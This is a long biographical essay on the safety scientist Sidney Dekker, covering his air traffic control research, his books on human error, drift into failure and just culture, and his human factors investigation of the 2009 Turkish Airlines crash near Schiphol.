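# Sidney Dekker: from human factors research and airline flying to safety science

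## Psychology degrees and a doctorate on air traffic control, to 1996

Sidney Dekker is a Dutch-born psychologist and safety scientist, and a professor at Griffith University in Brisbane, Australia. His field is human factors, the study of how people work with machines, procedures and organisations, and of how to design these to fit people. Most of his work concerns accidents in aviation, medicine and other hazardous trades, and what organisations do afterwards to the people who made the mistakes. In outline, his working life runs as follows:

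- 1996: doctorate, Ohio State University
- by 1999: Centre for Human Factors in Aviation, Linköping, Sweden
- 2004: full professor, Linköping University; later professor at Lund University
- 2008: part-time first officer on the Boeing 737, Sterling Airlines and then Cimber
- 2012: founder of the Safety Science Innovation Lab, Griffith University

From 2004 on, the years are the ones that Sidney Dekker gives on his own website.

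Dekker came to safety research from psychology, not from airline flying, though introductions to him tend to put "pilot" and "professor" side by side. He started flying at 14, according to *Prof. Sidney Dekker*, a speaker's profile from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers. But he dates his commercial licence, Boeing 737 rating and first airline post to 2008, four years after his full professorship. TechBeacon's *Sidney Dekker* puts the professorship and the 737 in the same order, though profiles of this kind often repeat what their subject has supplied.

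### Nijmegen, Leiden and a study of job insecurity

By his own account, Dekker took a master's degree in industrial and organisational psychology at Nijmegen in 1991 and another in experimental psychology at Leiden in 1992. *Sidney Dekker, Ph.D*, a biography from the Taos Institute, an American educational institute, names the same two universities. In his 2016 commentary *Job Insecurity Research is Still Alive and Kicking Twenty Years Later*, the occupational psychologist Wilmar Schaufeli recalls the study he carried out with Dekker, his student at Nijmegen.

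That study, Dekker's earliest well-known work, is about job insecurity rather than aircraft. Dekker and Schaufeli (1995), in *The effects of job insecurity on psychological health and withdrawal*, followed employees in four departments of a large Australian public transport organisation that were at risk of closure during a drastic reorganisation. The researchers took measurements in all four departments and again two months later. In between, management closed two of them. This created a redundant group of 32 people, whose job loss was now certain, and a control group of 63, who kept working under the same threat.

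Two circumstances made the comparison unusually clean. Neither the researchers nor the staff knew beforehand which departments would close, so nobody could sort people into groups by how well they were coping. The union had also negotiated terms that let redundant staff either move to other public service jobs or go home with a payment. Neither option reduced their income, so money worries could not explain a difference between the groups.

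People who had lost their jobs fared better than those still waiting to hear about theirs. Continued insecurity was associated with psychological distress, burnout and mental withdrawal from the organisation, and support from colleagues, managers or unions did not seem to protect anyone. Dekker and Schaufeli concluded that employers have to deal with the insecurity itself, because more social support will not make it harmless. Human factors researchers similarly change the conditions of work before they try to change the worker.

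Schaufeli overstates the design by calling it "double blind". Everyone knew who was in which group by the second measurement, and management had picked the departments rather than assigning them at random. Because income was guaranteed, the result also cannot be extended to redundancies that leave people poor. Still, the main finding has held up. Commenting on a review of three decades of longitudinal studies, Schaufeli accepts its conclusion that insecurity damages health, rather than poor health causing insecurity. Using German panel data, Mikucka, Arránz Becker and Wolf (2025) find in *Short- and long-term health effects of job insecurity* that each spell of insecurity does lasting harm to health, which a two-month follow-up could not have detected.

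Schaufeli counts the paper among the most cited in its journal, *Australian Psychologist*. The ranking site Academic Influence, on its page *Sidney Dekker*, ranks it first among Dekker's publications, with 534 citations to 529 for his 2011 book *Drift into Failure*. The count is automated and the margin is tiny, but the ranking is odd for a student project outside the field he became known for.

### David Woods and cognitive systems engineering

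At Ohio State University, Dekker moved into cognitive systems engineering, a branch of human factors that studies people and machines as one system doing cognitive work together. On an airliner, a researcher in this field would study what the autopilot shows of its own activity, what the pilot can infer from that, and how the two hand work back and forth, rather than studying the pilot's attention and the autopilot's reliability separately. *Contributors*, a biographical note on the psychologist David Woods, traces the field to the aftermath of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the partial meltdown of an American nuclear reactor.

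Woods helped develop the field, and Dekker did his doctoral research in the Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory, where Woods worked. According to Ohio State University, Woods has long studied how people coordinate with automated systems and has investigated accidents in aviation, nuclear power, critical care and space operations. He led studies with NASA in the 1990s on the safety of flight deck automation, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *David Woods*. Their topics included automation surprises, in which an automated system does something its operators did not expect and cannot readily explain.

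Dekker joined a NASA-funded project on the future of air traffic control. *Human-Centered Technologies and Procedures for Future Air Traffic Management* (Smith, McCoy and colleagues, 1996), an interim report dated July, lists him as one of seven authors, along with Woods, Nadine Sarter and Charles Billings. In the same year he co-wrote two chapters of Billings's book on aviation automation, according to his own publication list.

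The dissertation also dates from 1996. Academic Influence lists it as *The complexity of management by exception*, with a subtitle about cognitive demands and coping strategies in an "envisioned air traffic world". The site is unreliable on his education, since it lists degrees from Eindhoven and Amsterdam that no other biography mentions. But the dissertation title probably came from a library catalogue record, because the entry ends in a stray slash, which cataloguers put between a title and its author. The title also fits the subject of Dekker's conference chapter *Cognitive complexity in management by exception* (1996).

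### The plan to turn controllers into managers of exceptions

In management by exception, a process runs by itself and a human supervisor steps in only when something is going wrong. In 1911 the American engineer Frederick Taylor advised managers to read only condensed reports, in which an assistant had marked whatever departed from the average. When factories automated in the twentieth century, computers were used to mark these exceptions instead.

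In the mid-1990s the aviation industry wanted to apply the same idea to air traffic control. Under a proposal called free flight, which the advisory body RTCA set out in 1995, pilots would choose their own course, altitude and speed and do more of the work of keeping clear of other aircraft. Controllers would monitor flights instead of directing each one, and would intervene when aircraft could not resolve a conflict themselves or when the airspace became too crowded. The expected gains were more traffic, less routine work and possibly fewer controllers.

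The plan left open how a controller would know when to step in. Dekker and Woods took up that question in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, published in 1999. Engineers already had a ten-step scale of supervisory control, which ran from a human who does everything to a machine that decides everything and ignores the human. The scale did not explain how a supervisor decides to move from one step to another.

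Dekker and Woods also thought that the literature had not clearly distinguished anomalies from exceptions. An anomaly is a departure from the normal in the process, such as two aircraft on converging paths. An exception, in their usage, is a judgement that the people involved, here the pilots, are not handling the problem well or soon will not be. A computer can measure the distance between two aircraft fairly easily, but it is much harder to compute whether the crews are handling the problem, which is what the supervisor needs to know.

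The trouble they expected had a precedent in industry. A 1976 report on a newly automated steel mill at Hoogovens, in the Netherlands, described supervisors who could see little of what the automatic process was doing. The supervisors often let a fault grow because they were unsure whether stepping in would interfere with its automatic correction.

### An aircraft without a radio

Free flight did not exist yet, so the Ohio State researchers could not observe it. A full simulation would have had to wait until the designers had settled the details, when, in the researchers' experience, it is usually too late to change much. They therefore invented incidents that could happen in the planned system and had working professionals deal with them. By mid-1996, forty controllers, dispatchers, pilots and traffic managers had taken part in the project's studies. They commented on fictional reports of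 future accidents in some sessions and played out an event on a board in others.

Dekker and Woods report in full one of the incidents that participants acted out. The participants were four active air traffic controllers with a mean of 13.75 years' experience, a flight dispatcher with 10 years and a pilot with 32. They prepared with mock pages from future air traffic control handbooks. Then they gathered in front of a single drawn radar display, received a briefing like one given at a change of shift, and had to solve the problem together under the new rules. They could mark aircraft movements on the display as they talked. The researchers filmed and transcribed the session.

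The display showed two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft began to transmit 7600, the code for a radio failure, and its altitude reporting failed as well. The crew had just announced a climb, so the aircraft's height was unknown. Its flight plan ended at its airline's home base, which gave the crew a reason to continue there rather than land at the nearest suitable airport.

The group first tried to work out what the silent aircraft would do. One controller expected it to head for the nearest airport. Another expected it to fly to the approach point and circle there until its scheduled arrival time. The pilot doubted that most crews would continue to home base. Somebody suggested calling the airline's dispatchers, who might receive engine data that showed whether the aircraft was climbing, and somebody else complained about how much coordination this would take. The exchange raised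 a general worry for Dekker and Woods that, when authority is spread over many parties, all the knowledge needed to resolve an incident might exist somewhere in the system without anyone being able to put it together in time.

The group then discussed what to do about the rush-hour traffic flying towards the problem. The first and most drastic proposal was to take direct control of every incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might double the necessary spacing. Having every pilot announce each manoeuvre beforehand would overwhelm the controller with messages. Taking over only the leading aircraft would leave those behind free to do as they liked, and the mixture of controlled and uncontrolled traffic could push aircraft together. A general warning seemed feasible until someone pointed out that it could say nothing useful,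 since nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going.

One controller finally asked, "do we have to do anything?" Another suggested that the incoming crews would see the aircraft better on their own collision avoidance displays. The discussion stopped there, even though the failure in the scenario might also have affected the silent aircraft's collision avoidance equipment.

### Why early and late both fail

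Dekker and Woods found that the controllers in this discussion disagreed on three interrelated choices: when to intervene, how many aircraft to include, and how much authority to take from each.

The choices constrain one another, which puts the controller in what Dekker and Woods call a double bind. A controller who acts early does not yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so he or she has to restrict many of them. This adds a heavy workload, reduces capacity, and leaves pilots resenting an order they cannot see the reason for. A controller who waits learns which aircraft matter, but by then the situation has worsened and requires detailed instructions, which there is time to give to only a few. The rest stay under their own control in the same airspace, which the group had already judged dangerous.

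Rules about blame can add to the pressure on controllers to step in early. Smith and colleagues report one controller's warning that, if controllers were charged with an error whenever free-flying aircraft came too close, they would have to take over before the crews had a chance to resolve the problem. The researchers quote no one who wanted to risk relying on the pilots. It is also unclear whether practice would help. After talking with practitioners, Dekker and Woods expected controllers to go through a cycle. A close call would make them step in early, but doing so would remove any evidence of whether it was needed, and they would go back to waiting until the next close call.

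One session with six people is limited evidence. The researchers deliberately used a static display and set no hard time limit, so that the group could explore as many paths as possible. But the dilemma is about time, and nobody measured how long any intervention would take, so the claim that late action fails rests on the participants' judgement and the researchers' reasoning. Four controllers discussing a problem together may also raise more conflicting views than one controller would consider when deciding alone. Dekker and Woods say that their other incidents, among them thunderstorms, turbulence and a loss of cabin pressure, confirmed the link between the three choices, but they give no comparable account of those sessions. Their claim that training cannot remove the dilemma is an argument from its structure, since the participants were meeting the rules for the first time.

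They argue in their defence that an early study of an unbuilt system gets its validity more from realistic problems and real expertise than from a lifelike simulator. That seems fair for this purpose. Although the session could not measure how often free flight would go wrong, it showed that experienced controllers could not say how the job was supposed to work, even with all the time they wanted.

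### Alarms and a different kind of machine partner

Dekker and Woods argue that the obvious technical remedy, an alarm that sounds when aircraft come too close or traffic becomes too dense, only moves the decision into the machine, where somebody still has to set the threshold. If the alarm sounds late, the controller takes over a situation that is already deteriorating, and if it sounds early, it flags conflicts that a controller who knew the context might have dismissed. Either way, the work is fully automatic before the alarm and fully manual after it, so the human and the machine never handle the problem together.

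They recommend a machine that continuously shows how much effort it needs to keep the traffic within limits, and where and why that effort is rising, so that the supervisor can investigate before anything fails. Displays would show what could happen next and let a controller spot an abnormal pattern at a glance.

Controllers would also need interventions between doing nothing and steering every aircraft. In one of the project's other sessions, participants came up with one such intervention, which was to close a block of airspace and tell everybody to stay out. They found this sufficient and easier than giving each aircraft its own route. Dekker and Woods expected that fitting such options into a working system would take careful, repeated analysis, and their experiment did not test such a design.

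## Professor in Sweden: research, books and colleagues, 1996 to 2011

Dekker spent most of the fifteen years after his doctorate at two Swedish universities, Linköping and Lund, where he wrote his best-known books. The air traffic study had led him to ask how competent people, working with what they know at the time, end up in trouble. In Sweden he also studied how investigators, managers and courts interpret such cases afterwards.

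### From Linköping to Lund

Dekker's publications show that he was at Linköping before Lund. Most biographies mention only Lund, including The Conversation's, which introduces him as a former Lund professor. He signed an undated essay, *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, as associate professor at Linköping's Centre for Human Factors in Aviation. *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, submitted in 2001, gives his address as Linköping's division of industrial ergonomics. By 2007 he was at Lund's School of Aviation in Ljungbyhed, the address on an article by Dekker, Siegenthaler and Laursen (2007).

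Sidney Dekker lists a 2004 professorship at Linköping on his website. The addresses on his papers also fit that date, since he still used his Linköping address on a paper published that year, but none of them confirms the promotion.

At Lund he directed the Leonardo da Vinci Center for Complexity and Systems Thinking, according to The Conversation. The Taos Institute's *Sidney Dekker* describes it as a laboratory he founded. He had left by 2012, when Bergström's Lund doctoral thesis, *Escalation*, listed him as a co-supervisor from Griffith University. He also held visiting posts in Singapore, Melbourne and Manitoba.

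### The Field Guide and the two views of human error

Dekker had a draft of his *Field Guide* by August 2000. Ashgate published it in 2002 as *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, and the second edition, in 2006, had the broader title *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*. The first edition was for people who investigate accidents, but in its summary of the third, *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'*, Routledge addresses the book to any organisation that thinks it has a "human error" problem.

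The book contrasts two views of error. Dekker calls the old one the bad apple theory. The third edition, as reproduced in O'Reilly's *Two Views of 'Human Error'*, describes it as the belief that complex systems would be fine if it weren't for a few unreliable people, that human errors cause more than two-thirds of accidents, and that failures come as a surprise because they do not belong in the system. Managers who believe this will reprimand somebody, write another rule or tell everyone to be more careful. On the new view, an error is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system, and finding one is only the start of an investigation.

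Dekker and colleagues credit the new view to earlier work by David Woods, the psychologist James Reason and the anaesthetist Richard Cook, among others. In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, Dekker traces it to 1947, when Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied errors by American military pilots. Woods and Cook give the same account in *Perspectives on Human Error*. Investigators had blamed the pilots because the aircraft could be flown, other pilots flew it successfully and the necessary data were available. Fitts and Jones looked at how pilots interpreted the instruments and worked the controls, and found cockpit features that led them to make mistakes. Dekker's own contribution was mostly to turn this tradition into a working method and describe it in language that a safety manager would read.

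The method is largely meant to guard against hindsight. An investigator who knows the outcome also knows which signals mattered, and can easily trace the events that led to the crash and mark every point where somebody could have prevented it. In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, Dekker calls this the position of a retrospective outsider, and objects that it explains little. Saying that the pilot should have noticed something describes what did not happen, without explaining why what did happen seemed reasonable at the time. The investigator therefore has to go through the events step by step from the point of view of the people involved, and establish what they could see, what they knew and attended to, and what they were trying to achieve.

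In another paper, Dekker describes a maintenance decision that shows the difference. In 1997 mechanics in Oakland, California, checked the wear on a large screw and nut in the tail of an Alaska Airlines MD-80. The play between the two parts was 0.040 inch, exactly the maximum allowed. The mechanics replaced neither part, and in 2000 the assembly failed and the aircraft crashed into the Pacific. To an outsider, the mechanics had put a worn-out part back into service.

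It looked different from inside the hangar. Under the guidance, an assembly could stay in service with play between 0.003 and 0.040 inch, so a reading of 0.040 was within limits. The guidance did not make clear how fast the thread would wear from there, and Oakland had no replacement in stock. The job passed through several shifts over six days, a repeat check gave a better reading, and the aircraft left at three in the morning. An investigator who knows this can ask better questions than who signed the release, such as why the limit left no margin and why two checks of the same part disagreed.

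This kind of account makes a decision understandable but doesn't show that it was right. It also depends heavily on evidence of what people thought, because an investigator who is free to supply the reasons can make almost any decision look sensible. The Oakland record alone, for example, doesn't rule out that somebody repeated the check in the hope of a better number.

In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003), Dekker extended the argument to written procedures. An operator may stick to a procedure that does not suit the situation, or adapt it unsuccessfully. Critics can fault either choice afterwards, so telling people to follow the rules does little to resolve the problem. He and Woods had found a similar dilemma among air traffic controllers, who could intervene too early or too late.

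### Drift into failure

Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* (2004) is about a history of more than thirty years, in which the Oakland check was one episode. In the paper he sets out the idea of drift into failure, a slow movement towards an accident through small steps that each seem reasonable to those who take them.

On an MD-80, a motor turns a vertical screw, the screw drives a nut up or down, and the nut moves the horizontal part of the tail. In flight the thread bears about 5,000 pounds, and without enough grease it wears away. When Douglas launched the DC-9, the MD-80's predecessor, in the 1960s, it recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. After a year of service the wear turned out to be well above prediction, so Douglas added a regular measurement of it. Both intervals then grew, as Dekker reports:

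| Date | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s, as Douglas recommended | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | unchanged |
| 1988 | unchanged | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | unchanged |
| 1994 | 1,600 | unchanged |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

No step broke a rule, and the regulator agreed to the longer intervals between wear checks. Dekker argues that an airline has to stay safe and stay in business, but gets much better information about its business than about its safety. The hangar time saved by a longer interval is easy to measure, while any loss of safety is invisible as long as the aircraft keeps landing safely. Each year without an accident seems to justify the longer interval, which becomes the baseline for the next extension. At Alaska Airlines, the loss of safety was even harder to see because nobody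 required technicians to keep the wear measurements.

Dekker thought that the usual accident models could not represent drift. In these models, safety consists of layers of defence (regulator, manufacturer, airline, technician), and an accident happens when there is a path through holes in all of them. He accepted that such a model can identify the holes after an accident, but objected that it is static and does not explain how a hole formed or why the people next to it saw nothing wrong. He preferred the control models of the engineer Nancy Leveson, in which each level of a system sets limits for the level below and relies on reports from it. In these models, drift is a gradual loosening of the limits by people who get poor feedback.

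Dekker drew a radical conclusion about incident reporting, writing that in very safe systems "incidents do not precede accidents. Normal work does." The mechanics greased the screw at night, outdoors, from the basket of a lift truck, through openings that barely admitted one hand. One of them had taken to wearing a head lamp. Nobody reports conditions like these, because they are a normal part of the job.

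That goes too far even for his own case. The excessive wear in the DC-9's first year was a warning in the ordinary sense, and so was a reading at the limit in 1997. A plain failure also played a part. The screw recovered from the ocean floor showed no sign of adequate greasing at the last interval and may have gone more than 5,000 hours without it. Drift does help explain why that failure mattered so much. If greasing is due every 350 hours, one missed job means the part goes 700 hours between greasings, compared with 5,100 hours if it is due every 2,550.

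A more serious objection is that drift is easy to see only afterwards. The table looks like a slide towards disaster because the reader knows about the crash. Airlines also lengthen intervals when experience shows that a part lasts, and before an accident a table of those extensions would look much the same. Dekker partly concedes this, writing that only hindsight connects such decisions to actual risk and that "all open systems are continually adrift inside their safety envelopes". But if every system drifts, drift alone cannot distinguish a dangerous airline from a safe one. Someone would also have to know where the safety boundary is. Dekker asks for organisations that can recognise the boundary, steer back from it and recover if they cross it, and he ends with open questions about how they might do so. The case still supports some modest precautions, such as keeping the wear readings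 and comparing each new interval with the original engineering assumption instead of the previous interval.

The 2011 book *Drift into Failure* restates the idea using complexity theory, the study of systems whose behaviour arises from interactions among many parts. Dekker lists five features of drift: scarcity and competition, small steps, sensitivity to initial conditions, technology that behaves unexpectedly, and protective bodies that contribute to the trouble. The maintenance committees in the Alaska case are an example of such protective bodies. Investigators can use the list to decide where to look, but it doesn't measure how close an organisation is to an accident, so the objection about hindsight stands.

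### Who draws the line

Dekker's *Just Culture* (2007) is about what happens to people after a mistake. An organisation with a just culture responds to mistakes in a way that keeps people both accountable and willing to report. Most organisations that want a just culture try to separate honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate violations.

Dekker argues that nobody can find this line in the act itself. The book opens with a Swedish nurse whom the courts convicted after a baby died of a drug overdose. Words like "negligence" call for a judgement about what a reasonable person would have done, and whoever makes it usually knows the outcome. A nurse's colleagues, a hospital manager and a prosecutor may all put the same act in different places. Dekker therefore asks who has the authority to draw the line rather than where it runs. His article from the same year as the book, *Criminalization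 of medical error: Who draws the line?*, is listed among his Lund University publications in the university's *Sidney Dekker (Former)*.

He advises settling three things before an accident: who will judge, how much say to give people who know the work, and how far the law protects safety reports from prosecutors. Staff will stop writing reports if they expect them to end up in court.

This makes the consequences more predictable, but somebody still has to judge. Fellow professionals have their own reasons to be lenient, and a bereaved family may not accept their verdict. The book is also slightly at odds with the drift paper, in which Dekker had said that even a just culture would not reveal the Alaska mechanics' working conditions. The two positions are compatible if protected reporting reveals mistakes that people recognise as mistakes, but not those that have become routine. He later moved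 to a restorative version of just culture, which starts from the people who were hurt.

According to Dekker's website, Captain Chesley Sullenberger had a copy of the book with him on the airliner that he landed on the Hudson River. The site dates the landing to July 2014, more than five years after it happened.

### The dispute over folk models

Accident reports often say that a crew "lost situation awareness" or "became complacent". Situation awareness means knowing what is going on around you and what is likely to happen next. Complacency means trusting a machine so much that you stop checking it. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist who was then also a professor at Linköping, argued that such terms are everyday psychology presented as science.

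Dekker and Hollnagel made three criticisms of folk models, with complacency as the main example. A folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things that researchers can measure, it cannot be falsified, and people apply it to situations it was never meant for. It is easy to reason in a circle, saying that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent and then citing the missed warning as evidence of complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to rely less on inferred states of mind and more on what people observably do.

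Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 with a defence of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They pointed out that researchers had measured all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and had built computer models of them. They also argued that the constructs are distinct from performance, so using them to explain performance need not be circular. If a test of what a pilot knows about the traffic can predict how well that pilot will handle it, "situation awareness" is more than another name for success. They did not set out to defend complacency, the original example. They also had a stake in the dispute, because Dekker and Woods had mocked their framework for designing automation as "abracadabra" in 2002.

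In 2010 Dekker, the anthropologist James Nyce and others replied that constructs of this kind help to create the world they are meant to measure. That claim is harder to test than anything in the 2004 paper, and it does not refute the predictions.

Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, call Dekker and Hollnagel's 2004 critique "thoroughly debunked". They cite a meta-analysis of 243 studies, in which 89% of those using objective measures of situation awareness found that it predicted performance, with a mean correlation of 0.46. Mica Endsley did that meta-analysis herself and also devised one of the main tests of situation awareness. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, side with Dekker and Hollnagel, and say the correlation is only moderate after allowing for selective reporting. The two sides are closer than they sound, since a correlation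 of 0.46 is already moderate and accounts for about a fifth of the variation in performance.

The critics have a stronger case on workload. De Winter and Eisma point out that different measures of workload correlate only weakly. Theorists also insist that workload is not the same as the demands of a task, yet half the items in the most popular questionnaire are about demands.

Parasuraman and his co-authors showed that at least some of these constructs are measurable and useful for prediction, contrary to the broad charge that they are unfalsifiable. Dekker and Hollnagel's point holds best for accident reports, because nobody tested the crew's awareness in the minutes before the crash, and an investigator who infers its loss from the crash has not explained the crash. Dekker later also objected on moral grounds that courts and inquests had begun to accuse practitioners of losing situation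 awareness as if it were an offence. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to him, kept the concept but argued that systems, rather than individual people, lose situation awareness.

### Colleagues and the Lund master's programme

Dekker wrote much of this work with others, and several of the partnerships lasted. He, Woods, Cook and two other co-authors produced the second edition of *Behind Human Error* (2010), a book Woods's group first published in 1994. The author note in O'Reilly's version describes Dekker as a Lund professor and an active Boeing 737 pilot. He and Hollnagel published *The ironies of 'human factors'* in December 2024, twenty years after their folk-models paper.

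Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson were also central to resilience engineering, the study of how organisations keep control when conditions change. The founding group met in 2004 at Söderköping, near Linköping, and the three edited the field's first book in 2006. Dekker contributed a chapter, having already called for "engineering resilience into organizations" in his drift paper.

At Lund his research turned increasingly to medicine. Lund University lists articles on fetal monitoring and on injuries during gallbladder surgery, along with a 2008 letter against "aviation imperialism", though he worked at a school of aviation. Johan Bergström, whose doctorate Dekker co-supervised, studied how emergencies escalate on maternity wards and in simulations. Bergström found that teams that worked out each other's roles and needs coordinated ahead of events, while teams that concentrated on detailed plans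 did not. He thanks Nyce, Dekker's co-author in the folk-models dispute, for teaching him to write papers.

Dekker, Nyce and Bergström all have ties to Lund's master's programme in human factors and system safety, which takes working professionals from aviation, health care, policing and other fields. The programme celebrated its twentieth anniversary in June 2026. According to the conference volume, Woltjer and Bergström's *20-Year Jubilee of the MSc Programme in Human Factors and System Safety* (2026), Dekker gave the opening keynote and joined Nyce for a panel of teaching stories from the two decades. Carsten Busch, a graduate of the programme, asked in his paper whether the new view has an "evolutionary disadvantage".

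Another graduate, Stéphane De Wolf, writes in the same volume that alumni helped to get one of Hollnagel's methods of analysis into the safety management manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. He also wonders whether rule makers will turn every school of thought into a compliance checklist.

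## Flying the Boeing 737 and investigating the 2009 Schiphol crash

Sidney Dekker qualified as an airline pilot in 2008 while teaching at Lund. On his website, he lists a commercial licence with instrument and multi-engine ratings, the theory for an airline transport licence, and a type rating for 737 models from the -300 to the -900. He flew part-time out of Copenhagen for Sterling and Cimber as a first officer, an airliner's second-in-command.

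The website doesn't list an end date for this work or his total flying hours. The author note in *Behind Human Error* suggests he was still flying in 2010, but in January 2020 the NL Times article *U.S. pressured Dutch Safety Board to downplay tech faults* called him "previously a part-time pilot". He probably stopped around the time he moved to Brisbane, where he was working by 2012.

In 2009, the Dutch Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the Netherlands, commissioned Dekker to analyse the crew's part in the crash of a Boeing 737, the type of aircraft he flew as an airline pilot.

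### How flight 1951 lost its speed

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul with 135 people on board, crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a Schiphol runway on 25 February 2009. Five passengers and four crew members died, including all three pilots. The captain, who was also the instructor, had 10,885 hours on the 737. The first officer, a former fighter pilot on his seventeenth flight in a 737, had the controls. A third pilot sat behind them to observe the training.

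The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the trouble to the aircraft's left radio altimeter, one of two that measured its height above the ground. It showed -8 feet while the aircraft was still high in the air, and no failure warning appeared because the altimeter classed the reading as valid.

Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway less than 5.5 nautical miles out and kept it at 2,000 feet. That put it above the glide path, the sloping radio beam that leads down to the runway, so the crew had to descend quickly and slow down at the same time. Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) gives the sequence in universal time:

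- 09:24:13: The crew select a descent to reach the glide path from above. A second later the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, starts to close the throttles, and the cockpit display shows "RETARD".
- 09:24:46: The aircraft reaches the glide path at about 1,330 feet, and the autopilot begins to follow it.
- 09:25:04: The aircraft passes 1,000 feet with the landing checklist unfinished.
- About 09:25:20: The speed drops below the target of 144 knots at about 750 feet, and the throttles stay closed.
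- 09:25:48: The control columns shake at about 450 feet, to warn of an approaching stall.
- 09:26:02: The recording ends as the aircraft hits the ground.

The autothrottle had gone into a mode meant for the last moments of an automatic landing. This mode normally starts below 27 feet with the flaps extended, and a reading of -8 feet met the height condition. In this mode the autothrottle no longer holds a selected speed or protects a minimum one. The autopilot took its height from the right altimeter, which was working, so it kept the aircraft on the glide path. As the speed fell, it had to keep raising the nose to stay on it.

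When the warning came, someone pushed the thrust levers forward at once, but the autothrottle was still engaged and pulled them back to idle. The captain took control and the crew disconnected it. Dekker's timeline has full power about four seconds after the warning began. The Board puts it at nine seconds, by which time the aircraft had stalled with about 350 feet of height left. On Dekker's timing, the autothrottle accounts for most of the delay, while on the Board's, the crew left the engines at idle for several seconds after disconnecting it.

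### An automation surprise

Dekker finished his study on 2 July 2009, just over four months after the crash. He followed the method of his *Field Guide* and compared the voice and flight recordings with Boeing's manuals, training material, interviews at Turkish Airlines and research on cockpit automation. He distinguished between data physically available in the cockpit and data that a busy crew could have been expected to observe. He warned that recordings can never fully establish why people acted as they did, and presented his explanation as the most plausible he could find.

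His central finding was that the crew had suffered an unusual automation surprise. Usually the aircraft does something odd and the pilots notice it. Here the aircraft did what the pilots wanted for about 70 seconds, because it needed idle thrust to descend and slow down. The fault became visible only in the last 30 seconds before the warning, when the speed did not stop falling and the autothrottle did not change mode. The pilots had to notice two things that were not happening, and Dekker cites several studies showing that people are bad at this.

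The display was little help, since "RETARD" stood for two modes. In an ordinary descent it means the throttles have closed temporarily, and the pilots can soon move them by hand again. In a landing it means the throttles will stay closed. After the crew's selection, the display should have shown "MCP SPD", for holding the selected speed. Dekker thought a first officer on his seventeenth leg was unlikely to have this knowledge ready. That seems fair to the first officer, but it doesn't excuse a captain with nearly 11,000 hours.

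Research on where pilots look applies better to the captain. Dekker cites an eye-tracking study of 12 flights in which crews followed the full procedure for checking the display for only 29 of 512 mode changes. They never looked at about two in five of the changes.

The manuals also gave the crew reason not to worry. The crew knew something was wrong with the left radio altimeter. A false landing gear warning had sounded at 8,000 feet, the captain had said "Radio altimeter", and the third pilot reported an altimeter failure about 70 seconds before the stall warning. But the right autopilot was flying the aircraft, under the right flight control computer. According to Boeing's manual, "two independent radio altimeters" supplied height to the respective computers, so a pilot could reasonably conclude that the left one no longer mattered.

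This was wrong, because the autothrottle used the height reading from the left altimeter whichever autopilot was on. Dekker writes that it always did so. The Dutch Safety Board adds that it would have switched to the right altimeter if the left one had detected its own error. That exception made no difference on flight 1951.

Dekker also examined how Turkish Airlines trained its pilots and found that it exceeded the requirements. The first officer had spent two months in ground school, against a regulatory minimum of about three weeks. Another approved school, which Dekker studied for comparison, taught the aircraft's systems in ten days, mostly through computer-based self-study. Students there received all sixty multiple-choice questions on the final exam in advance, with the answers. From one question, they learned that pilots should not use the right autopilot if the right altimeter is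 inoperative. None of the questions Dekker quotes connects the left altimeter with the autothrottle. Two training programmes are a small sample, as he admits, but both met international standards.

Dekker has less evidence for his claim that the crew would have believed they had protected the flight from the left altimeter. In his summary he says only that they "may have" set up the cockpit for that purpose. The pilot flying sat on the right, which alone would explain using the right autopilot. A little over a minute before the descent, somebody also tried to engage the left autopilot, as the airline's procedures required. That would have brought the left computer and its altimeter into the approach. The manuals could have misled the crew, but the recordings do not show that the crew relied on them in this way.

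### The checklist, the go-around and Boeing's advice

Poor coordination between pilots is a common explanation for accidents on approach. Dekker tested this explanation on flight 1951 with conversation analysis, which examines exactly who speaks when. An Australian study of another crash had found pilots talking over each other, leaving remarks unanswered and correcting each other uninvited. Dekker found little of this on flight 1951, apart from the corrections expected from an instructor. The captain even told the first officer to take the checklist items one by one.

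The crew were courteous to one another, but nobody discussed what else the altimeter failure might affect. When the third pilot reported it, the captain replied with a drawn-out "Okay" and called the control tower.

The landing checklist took up almost exactly the 30 seconds in which the speed fell too low. Dekker sat in the captain's seat of a 737 and photographed the airline's checklist, a large laminated card, where a pilot would most plausibly hold it, and it hid the speed display. A 737 pilot would think to check this kind of detail. The card doesn't explain why the first officer missed the falling speed, since nothing blocked his view.

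The airline's rules required the crew to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet and go around for another attempt because the checklist was incomplete. Dekker explains their decision to continue by what NASA researchers call plan continuation. Early signs that an approach is manageable are strong, while later signs against it are weak and arrive gradually. The captain also had to give a student room to learn but step in before it was too late, a dilemma Dekker had already described among air traffic controllers. Dekker thought reminding crews of the rules would achieve little, and preferred airlines to reward every go-around, for example with a bottle of wine, without asking questions.

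Dekker's sharpest criticism was of Boeing's advice after the crash, which reminded crews to fly the aircraft and monitor their speed and altitude. He called this reminder "hardly credible" after three decades of research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation that almost never fails. The advice also left the design unchanged, so one faulty sensor could still close the throttles.

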